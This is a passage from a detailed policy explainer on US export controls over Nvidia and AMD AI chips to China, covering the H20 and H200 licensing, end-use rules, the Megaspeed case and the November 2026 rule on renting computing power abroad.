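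Processing tokens in batches lets a chip fetch the model's weights once for many tokens, so the H20 loses its advantage when batches are large. At 8 bits, each weight takes up one byte and is used in two operations per token. An H20 can process about 37 tokens at a time before computing takes longer than fetching the weights, while an H100 can process about 295. When generating text, DeepSeek usually processed up to 256 tokens per expert at once, and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* names memory access as the bottleneck on the H800. With a full batch of 256, an H20 would be limited by its computing speed.

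The H20 is also slow at reading a user's prompt, because the model processes all of the prompt's tokens together, which takes a lot of arithmetic. But an operator can use separate groups of chips for reading prompts and writing replies. DeepSeek already does this, with at least 32 chips for reading and at least 320 for writing. A company that has both H20s and faster chips could use the H20s for writing and the faster chips for reading.

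Training a model can also involve running it. Developers train reasoning models partly by having them write large numbers of sample answers and rewarding the good ones. Zhao and colleagues call the speed of generating these samples a "critical bottleneck." An H20 can therefore help train a reasoning model, even though it is a poor choice for the initial training run.

### The H20 from 2025 to 2026

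Nvidia sold the H20 in China without a license until April 9, 2025, when the US government told the company that it needed one. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter and a charge of $4.5 billion for chips and orders that it no longer expected to sell. The requirement also covers any other chip that matches the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two, according to Nvidia's quarterly filing for the period to July 2026. The government therefore restricted the H20 for features that the 2023 thresholds did not cover.

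The policy changed again about three months later. Becher writes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration assured Nvidia it could resume shipments. In August 2025 the administration announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if they paid the government 15 percent of the proceeds. According to Nvidia's filings, the first H20 licenses also came in August, though Fortune (2025) put them in July.

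Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the government had expressed an "expectation" of receiving the 15 percent share but had published no regulation to that effect (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia recorded no H20 sales to China in the quarter that ended in July 2025.

After that, the main obstacle was China. Its officials publicly questioned whether the H20 had hidden vulnerabilities, which Nvidia denied, and the Chinese government restricted purchases. In September 2025, China's antitrust regulators also made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them degraded chips, which it had made to comply with US law. The regulators said this broke the terms on which China had approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox.

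By November 2025, Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from licensed H20 sales, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2025). Nvidia stated in its filing for July 2026 that it had been unable to sell its H20 inventory under the licenses. It could still ship uncontrolled products, such as gaming cards, to China.

On November 17, 2026, Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper data-center products to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Hopper generation includes the H20 and the more powerful H200. Kress did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

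### Why a cap does not restrict use

None of these decisions changed the H20s already in Chinese data centers. The April 2025 license requirement applied to new sales, and the speed cap was already built into the chip, so existing H20s ran as fast as before.

A cap can still affect some kinds of work more than others. The H800's slower links make no difference to a job that fits on one chip. Its weak 64-bit arithmetic hardly affects a chatbot but could make physics simulations, which nuclear weapons designers rely on, dozens of times slower. This comes close to a restriction on use, but the chip does not check what a program is for. A weapons laboratory can run its simulation on H800s if it is willing to wait, and a university's climate model slows down just as much.

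Buyers can make up for a cap on chip performance by using more chips, nearly seven H20s for each H100, if they can get them. Adding chips would not get around a technical restriction that stopped each chip from running a certain task. In its filing, Nvidia mentions mechanisms that could disable or slow a chip after detecting unauthorized use, but only as something the US government might require in the future.

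## License conditions and rules on end use

US law distinguishes between uses of the same chip, which a speed cap does not. Most of these end-use and end-user rules are in Part 744 of the EAR. For example, a seller can normally export Nvidia's RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card that falls outside 3A090, to a shop in Shanghai without a license, but needs one to export the same card to a buyer there who it knows designs ballistic missiles.

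### Who and what Part 744 covers

| Rule | Items | User or use | Where |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons (sections 744.2 to 744.4) | Anything subject to the EAR | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and long-range missiles | Varies by weapon; worldwide for chemical and biological weapons |
| Military (744.21) | For China, listed categories, including 3A991 | Armed forces, national police and organizations that support military work | China and several other countries |
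| Military intelligence (744.22) | Anything subject to the EAR | Intelligence and reconnaissance units of the armed forces | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and a few others |
| Supercomputers (744.23) | Certain chips and computers, including 3A991 | Building, running or maintaining a supercomputer | Macau and arms-embargoed countries, including China |
| Entity List (744.11) | Usually anything subject to the EAR | Companies, institutes and people that BIS has listed | Worldwide |

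An H200 bound for China already needs a license under 3A090, so the end-use rules matter most for slower chips. BIS also uses several of these rules as conditions when it licenses faster chips.

The military rule covers both users and uses. A Chinese army office is a military end user even if it wants gaming cards for office work such as payroll. A private company becomes one if its work is meant to support military end uses, which include repairing weapons as well as building them. That part of the definition is much harder to apply, because a company's customers may be mostly civilian. A cloud company, for example, may serve a very large number of small businesses and one naval laboratory.

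The supercomputer rule, by contrast, applies regardless of what the machine computes. It can also cover chips that 3A090 does not. An RTX 4070 Ti performs about 40 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so about 5,000 of them in one large room would reach the rule's 32-bit limit. A seller who knew of a plan to build such a machine in China would need a license, even if the buyer intended to use it for weather forecasting.

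BIS can restrict sales because of the risk of a forbidden use, even if the seller doesn't know of one. It used this power for the letters of August 2022. Nvidia told investors that the government wanted to address the risk of military use of its chips in China and Russia. The first US restrictions on AI chips were therefore end-use controls in form, although they covered every Chinese customer for the A100 and H100.

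### The Entity List

The Entity List means that sellers do not have to judge a customer's purposes themselves. BIS has published the list since 1997, and it has included Huawei since 2019. A committee of officials from several departments can add a party by majority vote if specific facts give reasonable cause to believe that the party is involved, or is likely to become involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Removing a party requires a unanimous vote.

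The list restricts companies by name, so it can miss companies that BIS hasn't heard of. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions automatically to any company at least half owned by listed parties. In November 2025 it suspended that extension for one year as part of a trade truce with China. During the suspension, an unlisted company could buy goods that sellers were not allowed to send to its listed owner, unless another rule applied.

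The Defense Department keeps a separate list of "Chinese military companies." Being listed affects a company's dealings with the department but does not by itself create an export license requirement. A listed company does not necessarily meet the EAR's definition of a military end user.

### What a seller has to know

Most end-use rules apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. The EAR define this as positive knowledge or "an awareness of a high probability." BIS can infer such awareness if a seller consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids them. A distributor that forbids its sales staff to ask about customers' plans therefore cannot use their ignorance as a defense.

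BIS generally lets sellers rely on a customer's statements unless they notice a "red flag," such as a product that does not fit the buyer's business or a freight forwarder listed as the final destination. A seller who notices one must resolve the concern before going ahead with the sale.

Rules on use are weaker than rules on products because they depend on the exporter's knowledge. An exporter that ships an H100 to China without a license can face a civil penalty even if it honestly misread the control list. But sending a gaming card to an unlisted missile laboratory violates the end-use rule only if the exporter knew, or had reason to know, what the laboratory does. Criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison require a willful violation in either case.

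Resale makes it harder to prove what a seller knew. Suppose a manufacturer sells a server full of H100s to a distributor in Germany, a sale that ordinarily needs no license. The distributor sells it to a trader elsewhere in Europe, the trader sells it to a company in Shenzhen, and the company lets a missile institute use it.

The EAR apply to the server throughout, but the people who know most about its use are the hardest for the United States to punish. The manufacturer knows only its distributor and perhaps the customer named on the order, and it is liable for the later steps only if it had reason to expect them. The distributor may hold a signed statement that the server will stay in Europe. The Shenzhen company knows who uses the server, but US authorities cannot arrest its managers in China and may find no assets to seize. They can put the company on the Entity List, but that does nothing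 about the server it already has.

A license identifies the parties in advance and can require them to acknowledge its conditions in writing. BIS still has to find out if a Chinese buyer passes on a licensed H200 without permission, and its inspections in China depend on the Chinese commerce ministry's cooperation.

### Training a model as an end use

In May 2025, BIS issued a policy statement on how Part 744 applies to training AI models. It listed activities that could require a license: selling advanced chips to a foreign data center operator, changing the use of chips the operator already has, and providing support as a US person. These could require a license if the training was for a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country and the party involved knew that the model would serve weapons programs or military intelligence.

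That last condition is hard to meet. When a data center buys its chips, the model usually does not exist yet, and the developer may not have decided who will use it. A language model that answers customers' questions can also summarize intercepted messages. A seller may know that a Chinese company will train a model and still have no particular reason to expect military use.

The statement probably had more effect as a warning. A data center operator could no longer plausibly claim that it had never considered the risk, and BIS made clear that foreign companies could be added to the Entity List. The trigger for the November 2026 rule on renting chips, in section 744.24, is instead an amount of computing power, which a seller can measure.

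On the same day, BIS warned that anyone who used Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips risked violating the EAR. It reasoned that Huawei had probably designed or produced them in breach of US rules, and the EAR prohibit knowingly using such goods. The United States has little means of enforcing this use restriction inside China.

### The January 2026 route for the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on January 15, 2026 contains the most detailed conditions on use that BIS has published for AI chips going to China. An applicant seeking case-by-case review for the H200 or a similar chip must make nine certifications. If any is missing, and the applicant has not committed to supply it before export, BIS presumes denial.

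The route covers only exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States first. A direct shipment from Taiwan to China would face a presumption of denial. In its summary of the rule, BIS also describes the route as limited to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, but the regulatory text does not repeat that limit.

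Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries cannot use the route. They have needed licenses for these chips since October 2023, and BIS issued further guidance in May 2026. The requirement depends on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so a Chinese company's subsidiary registered in Singapore still needs a license. The January rule kept a presumption of denial for these subsidiaries. As a result, BIS will consider an application from Tencent, the Chinese internet company, for H200s in Shenzhen, but it presumes denial for the same chips in a Tencent data center in Tokyo. A Japanese company in Tokyo would ordinarily need no license.

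The table shows the main conditions, along with a 25 percent tariff that the government imposed separately.

| Condition | Who supplies the evidence | Who can check it | What in the chip enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed and memory bandwidth below the limits | Applicant | An independent US laboratory | Its built-in speed |
| No delay to US orders and no diversion of factory capacity | Applicant | BIS, from the applicant's data | Nothing |
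| Exports to China and Macau at most half of US shipments | Applicant | BIS, from shipment totals | Nothing |
| No military or weapons use | Applicant | BIS and other reviewing agencies | Nothing |
| Screening of the buyer's own customers | Buyer, through the applicant | BIS, from the written procedures | Nothing |
| Disclosure of certain remote users | Buyer, through the applicant | BIS, from the list of names | Nothing |
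| No transfer of trained models to undisclosed users | Buyer, through the applicant | BIS, if it learns of a transfer | Nothing |
| Physical security | Applicant | BIS, from the description | Nothing |
| 25 percent tariff | Importer | US customs | Nothing |

BIS reserves the right to confirm the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate." It expected the rule to add about 100 applications a year.

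**US supply.** The applicant must show that the exports will not delay any US order for its advanced chips, including newer models, or divert factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for US users. TSMC makes the H200 and the newer B200 on closely related processes, so the two can compete for capacity. BIS therefore has to judge what the factory would have made otherwise, and the applicant supplies most of the evidence.

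The **volume cap** limits total exports of a product to China and Macau to half of what the company has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. BIS describes the cap as a share of shipments in its introduction to the rule and as a share of total TPP in the regulation. The difference hardly matters, because exports of each chip are compared only with US shipments of the same chip.

The count of US shipments runs from the product's first commercial delivery until the license application. Every H200 sold in the United States since 2024 therefore adds to the allowance for exports to China, which does not shrink when US customers move on to newer chips. If Nvidia had shipped two million H200s to US customers, it could send one million to China.

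**Testing in the United States.** A laboratory has to confirm the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth and memory capacity before they leave the country. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal beyond its fee. It can test a sample from each batch if it chooses the sample itself. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason.

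The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the rule, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), describes the tests as covering "performance and security." The rule refers broadly to "technical capabilities and functions," but every specific item it lists measures performance. Laboratory tests can confirm that an H200 is no faster than Nvidia claims, but they can't identify who will use it in China.

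**Customers and remote access.** The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons purposes, and that no party to the transaction is on the Entity List. Prohibited users must not have remote access to the chips. The buyer describes how it screens its own customers, and the applicant forwards that description to BIS.

If the buyer plans to rent out computing power, BIS also gets a list of planned remote users that are located in, or have parent companies in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The buyer may not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. It also may not let prohibited parties use the resulting algorithms remotely. These last two conditions apply to what the chips produce, so they still matter after training has finished. They are also among the hardest to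 check, because someone can copy weights without moving the chips.

The administration collects its 25 percent charge as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China, and the charge does not restrict how the chips are used. The requirement to ship from the United States therefore serves both testing and revenue. Critics had objected that the 15 percent share of H20 sales was a tax on exports, which the Constitution forbids. A tariff on imports is probably easier to defend.

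### Approvals and deliveries

Applicants asked to ship 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026 and covered Nvidia and AMD chips, including the H200 and the MI325X.

If all the approved chips were H200s, their combined TPP would be about 13.9 billion, more than 17 times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allocated to most individual countries through 2027. To ship all the approved chips under the volume cap, Nvidia and AMD would need to have shipped about 1.76 million of the same products to US customers.

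Some of the largest approvals went to companies on the Pentagon's list. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports approvals for 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Together they account for about 31 percent of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this "calls into question whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review." He spoke of chips "shipped" to these companies, but the committee's figures are for approvals. Some of the approved companies joined the Pentagon's list only after BIS had cleared their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

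Far fewer chips had arrived by the summer. In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). The following month, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had each received about 10,000 H200s.

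China's government was the main obstacle to H200 imports. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which cites two people familiar with the matter. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, had reported in August that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. The EAR treats Hong Kong as part of China, so chips could be held there under a license for China.

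The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Reuters reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, which would be only $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips. A year earlier, an eight-chip H200 server cost about 2 million yuan in China, or roughly $35,000 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 70,000 chips. Earlier sales can hardly explain the difference if Kessler's testimony in July was accurate. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stockpile as sold, or the estimate is too high.

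Beijing also placed its own conditions on use. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies they could get permission to buy a limited number of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. The officials wanted companies to favor Chinese chips for running models. This policy would protect a market for Chinese chipmakers while giving AI developers some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are furthest behind.

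Chinese companies also bought large numbers of chips that needed no such license. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a slower Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. That total is almost 15 times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in the October quarter. The nine certifications do not apply to these cards, so the only US limits on their use are general ones such as those in Part 744.

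### The company with the vacant office

In November 2026, the New York Times reported that the Commerce Department had approved New Matrix, a Beijing company whose office appeared vacant, to receive H200s. According to Mills's summary of the investigation in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (2026), Chinese corporate records linked New Matrix's owners to Wise Road Capital, a private equity fund that BIS had put on the Entity List in 2024 for allegedly helping China acquire sensitive chip companies. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes a second approved company with similar problems.

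According to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), New Matrix was approved to assemble H200 servers, which would make it an intermediary rather than a buyer, as Mills treats it. The conditions on customer screening and physical security apply mainly to the "ultimate consignee," the party that finally receives the chips, so an assembler could handle thousands of H200s without having to describe the security of its own building.

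The Entity List condition applies to every party to the transaction. But New Matrix was not on the list, as far as the reports indicate, and BIS had suspended the rule extending the list to companies owned by listed parties. A link to Wise Road would therefore not have disqualified New Matrix automatically. BIS could still have refused the application, because it has wide discretion in case-by-case review. A visit would reveal facts such as a vacant office, which a certification might leave out.

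BIS may also have been working in a hurry. Kessler pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The Commerce Department defends its approach by citing the additional national security requirements in the January rule. Those requirements determine what applicants must submit, and their value depends on how carefully officials examine the submissions.

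### Should the United States sell these chips to China?

Kessler argued in the Bureau of Industry and Security press release that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem." Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, similarly argued that broad restrictions push other countries to develop their own technology and cost US companies the revenue that pays for research. In April 2026 he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country," according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

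Supporters can also argue that a licensed sale at least leaves a record. BIS learns who receives the chips, how many they get and who plans to rent them. It gets none of this information when a Chinese company buys the chips through unofficial intermediaries. By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in China, about three times the price a year earlier, so buyers had a strong incentive to use these intermediaries.

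The main objection is that these chips are useful for training advanced models and the conditions cannot limit the benefits to civilian use. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and Tencent's approval alone covered more than 70 times that many chips. A buyer that keeps every promise can still use licensed H200s for its civilian work and move other chips to military work. The January rule would not stop this, because its conditions apply only to the licensed chips.

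Much of the disagreement is about whether US sales slow the growth of China's chip industry. Mills reports that in 2025 Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of the country's AI server chips, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 55 percent from about 95 percent in 2022. Mills thinks this suggests that the controls accelerated domestic production. That is plausible, but China also supports its own chipmakers, and the figures cannot show how much of the change came from that support and how much from US restrictions.

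Beijing's response to the H200 is more informative, because the United States had approved the sales and Chinese companies wanted the chips. Beijing still held most of them back and tried to reserve the work of running models for domestic chips. This weakens Huang's argument, since China can protect demand for its own chips even when Nvidia's are available. It also means the approvals have so far added much less computing power to mainland China than their critics feared. If the reported stockpile exists, Beijing could quickly change that by letting the chips in from Hong Kong.

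## Renting chips abroad and the November 2026 rule

A Chinese AI company that cannot get H200s into mainland China can rent them elsewhere. It can sign a contract with a data center in Malaysia, for example, upload its data and programs, and download the results. The distance hardly matters. The text DeepSeek used to train V3 would fill roughly 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit line could carry to Malaysia in about 13 hours. The same line could return the finished model in about nine minutes. A company can also rent chips that it has almost no chance of importing, such as B200s.

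Until November 2026, US rules seldom prevented this, provided the chips had reached the data center lawfully.

### Why renting was not an export

The EAR apply to goods, software and technology, and an export happens when someone ships or transmits one of these abroad. In January 2009, BIS concluded in an advisory opinion (a written answer on how the rules apply to a particular situation) that selling computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed that position in 2014. The reasoning is that the customer gets the results of its own calculations while the chip stays with its owner. BIS treated software similarly, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A foreign customer could run a program on a US server as long as the customer could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

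BIS had no controls on AI chips when it adopted this position. It began to matter much more in October 2023, when BIS started requiring licenses for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Tencent then needed a license to install H100s in its own data center in Tokyo, but a Japanese company could buy the same chips without one and rent them all to Tencent. The seller would have needed a license only in special cases, such as when it knew the chips would train models for Chinese military intelligence.

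### Megaspeed's data centers

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, built a large business on this gap. It split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and set up a Malaysian subsidiary that soon bought nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia's most advanced products, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. Trade records showed that most of the chips came from the US branch of a Chinese company already under US sanctions for supplying China's military. At a rough price of $40,000 per chip, including a share of the server, $2 billion buys about 50,000 chips. That is roughly what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allocated to a whole country.

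The claim that Megaspeed rented computing power to Chinese customers is very different from the claim that some of its chips went to China, but people often confuse the two.

| Claim | Status | Did US rules forbid it before November 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Megaspeed's subsidiary bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products | Supported by trade records | Not in itself |
| Megaspeed rented computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies | Widely reported | Usually not |
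| Megaspeed bought chips on behalf of a Chinese company | Unresolved | Yes, without a license |
| Someone made false declarations when buying servers | Under investigation in Singapore | Singapore is investigating under its own law |
| Megaspeed's chips went on to China | Alleged by US authorities | Yes, without a license |

US authorities investigated Megaspeed for a long time before they blacklisted it. The Commerce and Justice Departments say that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents and Singapore law enforcement checked Megaspeed's sites and interviewed Alice Huang, its former leader. The Justice Department then took charge of the criminal investigation.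 After The New York Times wrote about Megaspeed in October 2025, Senator Tom Cotton asked Commerce to investigate the company, as Cherney reported for Reuters. Commerce did not add Megaspeed to its trade blacklist until November 23, 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025. In *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says the country does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but expects companies to take them into account. Singapore can therefore prosecute someone for lying about a server, but not simply for lacking a US license.

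Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rents space in data centers and brings its own servers and chips, according to Tan's *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (2026). This makes the chips harder to track, because the building's owner does not own the equipment and a departing tenant can take it along. Malaysian officials had visited the sites as part of regular monitoring, but the trade ministry denied that it had cleared the company. In November 2026 the ministry was working with customs to find out whether any of the chips had left the country, as AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026) reports.

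Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that month after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, but he was back in the post when he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the senators, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China," and said Nvidia would continue to investigate. He also said he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them or would divert them. These statements are about belief, but the legal test is broader. Under the EAR, a seller can have "knowledge" if it deliberately avoids learning the facts, so investigators will also want to know which warning signs Nvidia's staff saw and how they responded.

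Huang acknowledged that smuggling happens: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of putting national security at risk for years to raise profits, and asked why the government had let him (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

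The affair also exposed a dispute inside the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) stated that the rule on renting was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS normally drafts such rules itself. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, Chris McGuire, the former official who criticized the H200 approvals, took the wording as a sign that Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end."

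### What section 744.24 requires

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on November 19, 2026, the day it was published. It is an "interim final rule," which means it applies while BIS collects public comments. The comment period ends on January 19, 2027, and BIS can still revise the rule.

The central provision is a new end-use control, section 744.24 of the EAR. It requires a license to export, reexport or transfer AI chips if the sender has "knowledge" that they will go to a data center that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. In January 2025, 22 countries were under such an embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion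 Framework*. The data center can be in any country.

As under the 2023 license requirement, a company also counts if its ultimate parent, the firm at the top of its chain of ownership, is headquartered in one of these places. Indirect access counts too, so the rule as written still applies when a Chinese company rents through a reseller.

BIS reviews applications under the new section case by case. It is stricter when a Chinese company wants to put H200s in its own data center abroad, and applies a presumption of denial.

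The section covers chips under 3A090 and computers under 4A090, along with the related ".z" entries, software and technology. It excludes high-bandwidth memory sold separately. A data center that has only H20s is unaffected, because the H20 falls outside 3A090. A covered chip remains covered when it is built into a foreign-made server, however small its share of the server's value, because Morrison Foerster notes that the usual exemption for low US content does not apply.

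**Later changes of use.** A data center operator may buy chips for local customers and decide two years later to rent them to a Chinese company. If that would put the operator over the threshold, it needs a license first. This applies to whoever has the chips by then, even if they had no part in the original sale.

**Existing services.** Data centers that provided significant computing power to these companies before the rule was published have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions." BIS may have threatened restrictions rather than fines because an operator that continues an existing service is not exporting anything or changing how it uses the chips.

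The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems," the software that chooses which products an online shop displays or which videos a social network plays next. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is potentially valuable to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba. It is also hard to police, because a company could use its chips to recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night.

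The same rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to work with TSMC, because it narrows the ways a foundry can show that a chip is not a controlled AI chip.

### How many chips reach the threshold

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. Dividing this by each chip's TPP gives the smallest number of chips that exceeds the limit.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold | Eight-chip servers |
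| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 72 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |

A Chinese developer could rent 757 H100s from one data center without triggering section 744.24. At the speed DeepSeek achieved on its H800s, the developer could complete V3's main training run on those chips in just under five months. This would cost about $5.3 million at the rent DeepSeek assumed. But V3 is an old model by the standards of late 2026, and training a current frontier model on so few chips would take far too long.

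TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how many chips a company can use at once but not how long it can use them. Renting 757 H100s for a year provides far more computing than renting 1,000 for a week, but only the second exceeds the threshold.

A company could also try to divide its work among several data centers, so the rule adds together "linked data centers." Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two linked sites with 400 H100s each for the same Chinese customer would exceed the limit, but two unconnected sites would not. A company could use unconnected sites to answer users' questions, since each site can do that on its own. Splitting the training of one large model across sites is much less practical, because the chips would have to exchange partial results constantly over long distances.

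### What a data center has to know

BIS expects "robust due diligence" from data centers and chip sellers. They have to find out whether anyone in the listed places owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. An operator's usual customer records, such as a billing address and a credit card, are far from enough to show that.

Suppose a Malaysian data center rents 700 H100s to a company in Shenzhen and 100 to a startup in Singapore. The Shenzhen company's chips total about 11.1 million TPP, so the operator needs no license under section 744.24. Then the Shenzhen company buys the startup. Because the two now have the same ultimate parent, their shares are combined, and the total of about 12.7 million TPP puts the data center over the limit, even though nobody has installed a chip or signed a new rental contract. To notice the change, the operator has to monitor who owns its customers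 for as long as it rents to them.

An operator also has to know whether a customer resells computing power, and to whom. BIS refers to computing power provided to "an entity," while Morrison Foerster describes the threshold in terms of "companies." If a data center serves ten unrelated Chinese startups with 100 H100s each, it may matter a great deal whether BIS adds up their chips. A cautious operator would assume it does. An operator that relies on the exemption for recommender systems also needs to know what its customer is running, which data centers often promise not to inspect.

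Nvidia and other sellers need some of the same information before they ship. They can ask a data center's operator who its customers will be, but the operator may not have found them yet.

### Licenses for five countries

The rule's other main part depends on where the chips are going. Since November 19, sellers have needed a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion." This requirement does not depend on the 12 million threshold or on Chinese customers, so sending even one server of H100s to a Brazilian university would ordinarily require a license.

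Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller meets certain reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia while a local competitor waits for BIS to approve its order. The American company still needs a license under section 744.24 if its data center will provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

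The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. BIS also warns that it will consider measures against countries that tolerate evasion, including restrictions on their exports to the United States.

### A chip that never moves

Section 744.24 can apply even when an item neither crosses a border nor changes hands, which are the usual triggers for export controls. In the Malaysian example, the servers stay in the same racks and belong to the same company throughout. BIS can still require a license because the EAR define a change of end use within a foreign country as an in-country transfer.

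That change does not affect how the chip works. An H100 runs the programs its driver sends at the same speed for every tenant, and its firmware does not check where the customer's parent company is headquartered. The restriction is purely legal and works only if the data center refuses the customer.

Data centers are better placed to do this than chip sellers. Once a seller has delivered an H200 to Shenzhen, it has no practical way to take the chip back. A data center controls its customers' accounts, keeps records of their use and can cut them off within minutes. Renting chips to Chinese AI developers therefore gives the United States more continuing influence over them than selling does, as long as the operator cooperates. BIS's influence over an operator comes from the operator's need for more chips. An operator that already has all the chips it wants, or that Chinese investors secretly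 control, has much less reason to comply.

### Objections and replies

Some objections are about cost. Data centers may have to separate Chinese customers' computing from everyone else's, rewrite contracts and turn away business. Morrison Foerster expects that parts of the rule companies had not anticipated will have "major implications for a broad set of industries," and advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS combines linked sites. Huang argued before the Senate that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. A data center that wants to keep its Chinese customers might install Huawei chips for them, although BIS has warned that using some of those chips risks violating the EAR.

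BIS replies that it still supports the spread of American technology for "legitimate commercial purposes." The threshold and the exemption for recommender systems spare many ordinary customers from section 744.24, but they don't help buyers in the five listed countries, where the burden falls on companies with no connection to China.

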